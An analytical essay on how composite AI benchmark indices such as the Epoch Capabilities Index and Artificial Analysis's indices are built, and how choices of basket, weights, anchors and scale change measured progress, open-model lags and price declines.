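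Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with an outside measure, the time horizons published by the research organisation METR. An AI model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time the task takes people. The capability estimates explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, compared with a median of 62 percent for single benchmarks with enough data. This is good evidence that combining benchmarks adds information, though METR's tasks are mostly about software.

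When Ho and colleagues replaced the S-shaped formula with a straight line cut off at 0 and 100 percent, the line explained 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, compared with 86.4 percent for the S-curve. The two fits are too close to show which shape is correct. The S-curve is a reasonable choice, but the convenient results that follow from it, such as equal gains in log-odds, are partly assumptions.

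Ho and colleagues also used simulated data to test whether the method would detect a sudden doubling in the rate of progress. When the noise was moderate, it usually detected the change within two or three months. But it also indicated an acceleration in 38 percent of simulations that had none, so they recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate.

The method works least well on the newest benchmarks, which are the ones a compiler most needs when the old tests saturate. When nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues think the estimated difficulty is probably too high.

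The units are another choice that the data can't settle. Write C for capability, D for difficulty and α for the slope, and define K = e^C and E = e^D. The formula then becomes:

Expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + (E ÷ K)^α)

The expected scores don't change, but steady growth in C is exponential growth in K. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* similarly argues that the ECI's roughly straight-line rise and the exponential rise in time horizons are essentially the same picture with different vertical axes, neither of which really measures capability. Epoch AI says that, in theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the ECI scale, but benchmark scores alone can't confirm this.

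### The Progress Index

The Progress Index also uses item response theory, but Artificial Analysis describes it without giving a formula, anchor models or a rule for revising old scores. Without these details, outsiders can't tell how much of a change in the index comes from new models and how much from re-estimating old ones.

Some uses of the index don't depend on its units. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how many days open models took to match earlier scores by closed ones. On December 3, 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. This lag would be the same with C or K on the vertical axis, because it depends only on which model scored higher and when. Gaps measured in points are less robust. When Artificial Analysis launched version 5 of the Intelligence Index, it reported that the gap between closed and open models had widened from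 3 points to 12, but the basket had also changed.

### Is there one capability?

The ECI formula assumes that a single number can represent everything a model can do. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, tested a similar idea from research on human intelligence, where people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, with scores for 42 percent of the possible model-benchmark pairs.

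Krakauer used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted average of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. Nineteen models had scores on all five of the main benchmarks, and one such average accounted for 90 percent of the variation. The usual figure for human tests is between 40 and 60 percent. A smaller set of four benchmarks gave different results in different periods:

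| Period | Models | Variation explained by one component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer interprets the fall to 64 percent as a sign that models were becoming more specialised when reasoning models arrived. But the last period has only four models, so one component must explain at least a third of the variation whatever the scores are. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small for a firm conclusion.

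Saturation could also explain part of the fall. By late 2024, leading models were close to the maximum on some of the four benchmarks. The analysis rescales each benchmark to the same spread, so a difference of one or two points near the ceiling counts as much as a large difference elsewhere. Random errors on an old, easy test could therefore look like a second capability.

The 90 percent figure has the opposite problem. As Krakauer points out, models went from being bad at everything to being good at everything. Two unrelated skills would appear closely connected if developers had improved both over the same years. This matters less for an index of progress over time, which is meant to measure that shared improvement, than for a comparison of two models released in the same month.

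Individual results provide better evidence of specialisation. Ho and colleagues found that several Claude models did better than predicted on the coding test SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which asks where a photograph was taken. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. For such cases, Epoch AI also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. In Epoch AI's example, a model could have an ECI of 160 in mathematics and 155 overall.

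Other researchers have added more dimensions. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* estimates four skills for each test-taker, partly because some tests are trivial for people but hard for AI models. Putting both groups on one scale would require the tests to have the same order of difficulty for each group, and they don't. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* found steady, almost always linear progress on every dimension it could observe. It had no questions above the fifth level of difficulty, so its estimates for the best models are less reliable. If these trends are right, a single index gives a fair picture of the long-run direction of AI progress, but the speed it shows still depends on how much weight each skill gets.

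### Missing scores and hidden weights

Most possible scores are missing from these data sets. Old models have few scores on new, hard benchmarks, and new models have few on old, easy ones. These gaps need not bias an item response model, because the formula allows for differences in difficulty, but the results are biased when scores are missing because they were bad.

Suppose a model's capability equals the difficulty of two benchmarks, each with a slope of 0.1. Its expected score is 50 percent on both, but by chance it scores 60 on one and 40 on the other. Using both scores gives the correct estimate of its capability. If the developer publishes only the 60, the estimate is four points too high on the capability scale. When many developers do this on the same benchmark, the errors partly cancel, because the benchmark's difficulty is underestimated and a good score on it raises the capability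 estimate by less.

Epoch AI acknowledges this risk. It runs some benchmarks itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish bad scores as well as good ones. Ho and colleagues introduced another source of bias by using the highest result when they had several for one model under different test settings. A model with many published results therefore had more chances of a lucky one.

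The item response model also has weights, although nobody chooses them. How much a score affects the estimate of a model's capability depends roughly on how sharply the expected score responds to capability, compared with the noise. From the ECI formulas, that gives:

Weight ≈ slope² × μ × (1 − μ) ÷ σ²

With equal noise and an expected score of 50 percent on both, ARC-AGI would get about seven times the weight of WeirdML, because (0.21 ÷ 0.08)² is 6.9. A benchmark's weight also falls as it saturates. At an expected score of 95 percent, it has 19 percent of the weight it had at 50 percent, so an old benchmark's influence on the latest models' ratings fades even if the compiler keeps it.

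This formula does not reduce the weight of benchmarks when several test the same skill. Suppose a model's coding scores imply a capability of 160 and its mathematics scores imply 150. With one equally informative benchmark for each skill, the model's ECI is about 155. If researchers wrote two more coding benchmarks that were equally informative and also implied 160, its ECI would rise by 2.5 points to about 157.5.

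Attention shares therefore return as hidden weights, because a skill counts for more when it has more benchmarks and more models are tested on them. Ho and colleagues say their own selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. They suggest choosing benchmarks more carefully or giving more weight to the relevant ones, but both would again rely on the compiler's judgement. They also suggest fitting the statistical model to individual questions. Splitting one benchmark in two would then no longer change the score, but a skill with more questions would still count for more.

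### Revising old scores or freezing them

Epoch AI estimates all its models and benchmarks together, so a new result can change any model's past ECI except those of the two anchors, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which are fixed. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even if the model has no new scores. Suppose new data shrink the estimated gap between the anchors by a tenth but leave another model's estimated lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet unchanged. Rescaling the gap to 20 points would then raise that model from 170 to about 174.

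When Epoch AI launched the index, it said its rough plan was to keep the same two anchors as it added benchmarks. It has since said it may revisit them. Changing the anchors would rescale every score but leave the ratios between score gaps unchanged, so it would do less harm than a hidden change in the underlying estimates.

Alternatively, a compiler can keep the published capabilities of old models fixed, use their results on a new benchmark to estimate the benchmark's difficulty and slope, and then use that benchmark to place new models on the scale. Adding a benchmark this way never changes an old score. Artificial Analysis similarly uses frozen AA-Briefcase ratings in its Intelligence Index, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000.

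Freezing a benchmark's difficulty also preserves any error in it. If the frozen difficulty is three points too high, every later model placed by that benchmark alone will be rated about three points too high. A joint estimate can correct the mistake once better models have taken the test. Frozen errors also build up as benchmarks are replaced. If each new set of benchmarks adds an independent error of about two points, the typical error after five changes is √5 × 2, or about 4.5 points. Errors in the same direction build up faster, so five errors of one point each add up to five points. New benchmarks probably do cause errors in the same direction, because their difficulty tends to look too high at first.

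Diewert calls the general version of this choice the extension problem, and regards it as unsolved. Published CPI figures stay fixed because pensions and contracts depend on them, while the BEA revises the PCE index to use better data. Few payments depend on an AI index, so the case for revising it is stronger. A compiler should still keep every earlier edition available, so readers can distinguish progress by new models from revisions to old models' scores. If a law or safety policy set a threshold on the scale, a fixed series would be better, perhaps with a moving window like the one for scanner data.

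## How much does the choice of index change measured AI progress?

Anyone who joins benchmarks into one series has to choose a basket, weights and a scale. In 2026, estimates of how far the best open models were behind the best closed ones varied widely depending on these choices.

### The gap between open and closed models

In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, the Doubleword analysis, Dborin (2026) first used the Intelligence Index alone to measure how far open models lagged behind closed ones. For each month, Dborin took the best open model's score and looked up how much earlier a closed model had reached it. This lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through it reached zero on December 3, 2026. The average lag over 18 equally weighted measures, including the Intelligence Index, had stayed flat at just under five months, so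 extending it gave no catch-up date.

The two methods can disagree so much because the composite's lag depends mostly on the test where scores rise fastest. Suppose the best closed models gain 20 points a year on a coding test but only 2 points a year on a reasoning test, and the best open model is level with them in coding and 2 points behind in reasoning. Its lags are zero and twelve months, which average six months. On a composite that averages the two scores, the open model is 1 point behind and closed models gain 11 points a year, so the lag is about one month. In Dborin's data, open models had caught up most in coding.

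On December 3, the lag Raschka calculated from the Progress Index was 93 days. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached in early September. The lag was 64 days when K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4, and it grew by a day each day because no better open model appeared. Lags at release have not steadily declined either. The figure was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, then 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon Ergo, which came out on December 1.

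The forecast of a zero gap was therefore wrong by three months. The Intelligence Index may not have caused the error, since any falling line reaches zero if extended far enough. Raschka's figure also comes from a different index and from models that did not exist in June, so it can't show which of Dborin's two calculations was better.

SemiAnalysis split the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agentic) and used a separate set of benchmarks for each. In each new era, open models took half as long as in the previous one to match the era's first closed model. This could be true even if the average lag is flat, because closed developers keep improving after an era's first model, and Dborin measured the distance to the best model at the time. Three eras allow only two comparisons, so there is little evidence for the halving pattern.

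The gap between closed and open models also changes when the basket of tests changes. When Artificial Analysis replaced version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index with version 5 in October 2026, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the new version and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46. Opus 5.5 led on three new or revised tests, by 31 points on HLE-Diamond, 25 on Terminal-Bench-Science and 16 on the hard subset of CritPt. These tests have weights of 10, 15 and 10 percent, so they account for about 8.5 of the 12 points.

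Version 5 also spreads scores further apart. The difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5's scores at its highest and lowest effort settings was 20 points in version 4.3 and 29 in version 5. For GPT-6.1 Sol, it rose from 10 points to 20. If a version 5 point is worth 50 to 70 percent of an old one, the new gap of 12 points equals 6 to 8 old points. That is still at least twice the old gap, so the wider spread explains part of the increase, and the content of the new tests probably explains the rest.

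The definition of "open" made an even larger difference. Kimi K3.1 Pro's developer had not yet released the model's weights when version 5 came out. The best models with released weights scored 32, which put them 26 points behind.

### Prices adjusted for capability

Zhu faced a similar problem in measuring how fast the price of AI services has fallen. The study combines 21,024 posted prices, mostly from archived web pages, for 3,208 models with a capability scale fitted to 4,605 benchmark scores. The revised version, from November 2026, compares two kinds of price index from January 2025 to July 2026.

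A matched-model index, which follows each model's own price from month to month and averages the changes, fell by 0.07 a year in logs, or about 7 percent. A hedonic index estimates what a given level of capability costs each month, whichever models supply it. Zhu's main hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year in logs, or about 40 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 10 to 59 percent.

The two indices differ because developers rarely cut the price of an old model and tend instead to release a better one at a similar price. Suppose one model costs $1 and another, one unit more capable, costs $2. A third model then arrives that is one unit more capable than the second but also costs $2. If price had kept doubling with each unit of capability, it would have cost $4. A matched-model index shows no change, because the two old prices haven't changed. A hedonic index that keeps the doubling pattern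 counts the third model as half price, and the geometric mean of the three price changes is a fall of 21 percent.

Zhu estimates the pattern with a regression that explains the logarithm of each price by the model's capability and the month. With β for the increase in log price that goes with one unit of capability, the index moves as follows:

Change in index = change in average log price − β × change in average capability

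Over the period, this averages 0.07 − 0.58 = −0.51 a year. The average price on sale rose, so new models' greater capability accounts for the entire decline.

The decline was also uneven, with half of it coming in February and September 2025. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini arrived in February, and the small versions of GPT-5 in September. In each of the three months with the largest falls, models already on sale moved the index by no more than 0.002. The index did not fall from January to July 2026. Starting the period one month later, after the February arrivals, reduces the annual rate from 0.51 to 0.43.

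The first version of Zhu's study gave a faster decline of 0.73, because its data ran to August 2026. August was the only month whose prices came from live web pages instead of the archive. Models with prices in both July and August showed a median change of zero, so the apparent fall in August was a level break caused by the change of source. Zhu has also withdrawn the first version's result for the price of a completed task. The new estimates range from a large fall to a large rise, so they don't show whether that price has stopped falling.

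### The effect of removing six benchmarks

Zhu's capability scale depends on ten anchor benchmarks that link older models to newer ones. On six of them, models from different years scored differently even after Zhu controlled for capability. This could be because later models trained on the questions, but models from different years also differ in other ways.

Zhu refitted the scale without these six benchmarks, keeping the same models and prices. The order of the models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998 between the two versions. The price index changed much more, by an amount that depended on which of three methods Zhu used to handle the uncertainty in each model's capability. Point estimates ignore it. Regression calibration moves the least certain estimates towards the average for models that first went on sale in the same month. Plausible values, the method Zhu had registered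 in advance, replace each estimate with 20 random draws, which weakens the measured link between capability and price.

| Treatment of uncertainty | Annual fall in logs, all ten anchors | Without the six | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible values | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.17 (−0.32 to 0.67) |
| Regression calibration | 0.75 | 0.35 | 0.40 (0.23 to 0.59) |
| Point estimates | 0.89 | 0.38 | 0.51 (0.30 to 0.74) |

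Removing the six benchmarks cuts the measured rate by more than half under two of the three treatments. Under the registered treatment, the difference is small enough to be due to chance. Zhu doesn't know which treatment is correct.

Almost every model kept its rank, but the price index changed more because it uses the distances between models. With point estimates, the average capability of models on sale rose by about 1.5 standard deviations with or without the six benchmarks, while β, the price difference associated with one standard deviation of capability, fell from 1.00 to 0.48.

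The slower rates aren't necessarily closer to the truth. Zhu's own audit picked the six benchmarks, so removing them can't confirm that they were faulty. Seven of the ten anchors are older than nearly every model in the data, so the planned main test for leaked answers couldn't be run on them. But in all six cells of the table, the central estimate of the hedonic decline is 4.7 to 12.3 times the matched-model estimate.

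### Measures that agree

In other studies the choice of measure matters much less. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied how quickly a model loses its share of revenue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to models. A model's capability stays fixed after release while its rivals improve, so they predict the annual loss as:

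Rate of loss = θ × (1 − s) × g

Here θ measures how strongly a model's market share responds to its capability, s is its current share, and g is how much the best model's capability grows in a year. Zhang and colleagues estimated the rate twice for the same 93 models, once with their own capability scale and once with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which a different organisation builds from different benchmarks.

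| | Their own scale | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Response of share to capability, θ | 1.85 | 2.05 |
| Growth of the best model's capability, g | 1.24 a year | 1.16 a year |
| Rate of loss, in logs | 2.27 a year | 2.34 a year |

The two rates are within three percent of each other, and both mean that a model loses about 90 percent of its share in a year. Their components differ more, with θ 11 percent higher and growth 6 percent lower on the ECI, but the two differences nearly cancel.

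Doubling every capability score would double g and halve θ, leaving the rate unchanged. Only a change in the relative distances between models can affect the result. Zhu's calculation, which multiplies β by a gain in capability, is also unaffected by a change of units, but its result still halved when the anchors changed. Together, the two studies suggest that the risk comes mainly from changing the benchmarks that connect one generation of models to the next. Zhang and colleagues compared two complete scales with a correlation of 0.95, while Zhu removed more than half of the links.

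The close match in the depreciation study is also partly luck. The standard errors of the two θ estimates are 0.48 and 0.40, far larger than the difference between the final rates. The agreement also weakened when Zhang and colleagues measured capability from narrower baskets of tests. θ fell by 10 percent with only knowledge tests and by 30 percent with only tests of models working as agents. They attribute this to the extra noise in a measure with fewer tests.

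Other agreements are weaker evidence about rates of progress. Gringras and Salahshoor found a correlation of 0.934 between the ECI and Chatbot Arena ratings. This supports using either measure to decide which of two models is generally better. But a correlation stays the same if one scale is stretched, so it can't confirm that the two measures show the same rate of progress.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

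Epoch AI used the ECI to test whether progress had accelerated. Of 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines to their scores, and the best fit had the lines meeting on April 8, 2024. The record score grew by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, a ratio of 1.85, which Epoch AI rounds to a 90 percent acceleration.

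The 90 percent interval for the ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, so the data support some acceleration but not a precise amount. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain, with an interval from March 2023 to August 2024. Two lines fit better than one, even after a penalty for their extra parameters. When Epoch AI resampled the records 2,000 times, the two-line model scored better in 90 percent of the samples on one standard criterion and in about 80 percent on a stricter one.

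Epoch AI did not compare its two straight lines with a smooth curve that gets steadily steeper, so the data may show gradual acceleration rather than a sudden change in April 2024. Ho and colleagues' simulations also showed that a search of this kind can easily find an acceleration that isn't there.

Progress before the break was also uneven. The first GPT-4, from March 2023, has an ECI of 125.8, and GPT-4 Turbo, from April 2024, has 127.3. That is a gain of 1.5 points in thirteen months, while the fitted line for that period rises 8.3 points a year. Part of the reason may be that GPT-4's score is uncertain. Its 90 percent interval runs from 114.6 to 132.7, and a lower starting score would make progress over the following year look much faster.

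Epoch AI found supporting evidence in METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks that models can complete. Growth in these time horizons accelerated by 40 percent in October 2024. The rise of reasoning models roughly coincided with both changes and could explain them.

### Capability has no natural unit

The claim that progress nearly doubled in speed assumes that an ECI point represents the same amount of capability everywhere on the scale. Critics of such scales object that nothing guarantees this, because another curve could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

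The same problem arises without item response models. Time horizons are measured in minutes, a well-defined unit, but a compiler still has to decide whether to measure progress in minutes gained or in doublings. Epoch AI's data for three models show how much this choice matters. The time horizon was 5.4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 18.7 minutes for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 137 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025).

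| | GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes gained a year | 10 | 105 | 10 times |
| Doublings a year | 1.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 times |
| ECI points gained a year | 3.3 | 17.7 | 5.4 times |

The first two rows use the same measurements, but one shows a speed-up more than five times as large as the other. The ECI row uses a separate measure, and the uncertainty about GPT-4 affects its first figure.

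The choice of scale can remove the acceleration altogether. If each model's score is the date on which the best available model first reached its level, the frontier advances by exactly one year every year and cannot accelerate. Raschka's lags use this scale. They don't depend on the units of capability, but for the same reason they can't show whether the leading models are improving faster than before.

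ECI and time horizons are different measures, and both accelerated in 2024, which is some evidence that the speed-up did not come only from an arbitrary scale. But the two scales could share a flaw. Both join easier, older tests to harder, newer ones, and evaluators wrote many of the new tests to assess maths, coding and long chains of reasoning just as reasoning models arrived. If the newer tests respond more sharply to the skills that were improving fastest, both scales could bend upwards at about the same time. An item response model estimates each benchmark's slope and can correct for some of this, but only if the curve it assumes is close to the true one and a single capability comes close to describing the models' performance.

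A better reply is to choose a unit that people already care about for other reasons, such as hours of work or money. Zhang and colleagues' results provide one by translating capability into market share. One standard deviation of capability multiplies a model's share of tokens by about fifteen, other things equal. But the multiple depends on θ, which differs between uses. In programming θ is 3.0 and the multiple is about 21, while in trivia θ is 0.5 and the multiple is only 1.7.

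The exchange rate also changes over time. In a simpler version of the estimate, θ fell from 3.19 before May 2025 to 2.56 afterwards, so the same gain in capability brought less market share. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that traffic had concentrated on a few leading models of similar capability. An index measured in market share would have recorded slower progress because of a change that had more to do with customers than with models.

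The objection is strongest against statements such as "progress is 1.85 times as fast" and much weaker against claims about order and dates. It also doesn't undermine the use of practical units such as minutes, which can reasonably matter to someone who uses a model for day-long tasks. Someone choosing between models may care only about which is better. Epoch AI's estimate is fair evidence that record benchmark scores rose faster after early 2024 on a scale that converts scores in a standard way, but it is poor evidence of how much faster capability itself grew.

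### Weights, basket and scale

Most of these comparisons change several things at once, so they can't show how much each choice matters by itself.

| Comparison | What changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dborin: composite or average of 18 lags | Weights, basket and the order of averaging | Gap closes in December 2026, or stays near five months |
| Artificial Analysis: version 4.3 or 5 | Weights, basket and spread of scores | Gap of 3 or 12 points |
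| Zhu: ten anchors or four | Basket, and with it the distances between models | Annual fall of 0.75 or 0.35, with regression calibration |
| Zhang and colleagues: own scale or ECI | Basket and scale | Rate of 2.27 or 2.34 |
| Time horizon: minutes or doublings | Unit only | Speed-up of 10 times or 1.8 times |
| Zhang and colleagues: matched prices, equal or by usage | Weights only | Fall of 14 percent or rise of about 11 percent a year |
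| Zhu: hedonic prices, equal or by usage | Weights only | Annual fall of 1.94 or 3.07 |

The last two rows best isolate the effect of weighting, and both concern prices. Zhang and colleagues tracked the prices of models that stayed on sale from one week to the next. These prices fell by 14 percent a year with equal weights, but rose by about 11 percent a year with weights proportional to the tokens people bought. Two popular models account for most of the reversal. Gemini 2.5 Flash roughly tripled in price in July 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Flash nearly quadrupled in August 2026, when their developers ended promotional launch prices.

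Zhu's test covers 56 models with 2025 usage data. Weighting by usage raised the hedonic rate of price decline from 1.94 to 3.07 a year in logs. The sample is small and the intervals overlap (1.05 to 2.80 unweighted, 1.70 to 4.06 weighted), so the direction of the change is more believable than its size. These results are for one marketplace, but they show that weights can matter as much for AI prices as any other choice, and can even reverse the sign.

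The comparisons that isolate the effect of benchmark weights cover model rankings at a single date. For example, switching to equal weights reversed the order of Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon in the Vals Index. These comparisons don't show how weights affect measured growth over time. Testing that would require recalculating several years of progress with different weights while keeping the models and benchmarks fixed.

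No study appears to have computed a chained Fisher index of benchmark scores. Zhu calculated a Törnqvist index, which is closely related to Fisher's, but used matched prices of models in the 2025 sample rather than benchmark scores. That index rose by 0.18 a year in logs, compared with 0.24 for an unweighted index, and both estimates have wide margins of error.

The nearest thing for scores is a linked version of the Intelligence Index, which Zhang and colleagues built as a check on their main capability scale. Artificial Analysis had rescaled the index so often that the same models' median scores after a change were between 56 and 88 percent of their scores before it. Zhang and colleagues removed these breaks with a regression that splits the logarithm of each published score into two parts:

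Log score = quality of the model + effect of the publication date

The regression holds each model's quality fixed, so when the scores of old models fall together, it attributes the fall to the date. This is in effect a splice through all the models scored on both versions, instead of through one or two. Like the simpler splices, it can't allow for models that change places between versions, but the errors seem to have had little effect on rankings. The linked index had a rank correlation of 0.99 with Zhang and colleagues' item response scale, and the effects of capability on market share estimated from the two measures were within ten percent of each other.

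This linked index uses the weights that Artificial Analysis chose for each version and has no attention shares, so it can't be used to measure what a Fisher formula would change. A chained Fisher index would need every benchmark's scores for two adjacent periods and the amount of attention each benchmark received in both. In the earlier two-benchmark example where the easy test improved faster, switching from the Laspeyres to the Fisher formula raised measured growth from 75 to 81 percent. This difference is small compared with the effects of changing the anchors in Zhu's study or the unit of a time horizon, but nobody has yet measured it with real scores.
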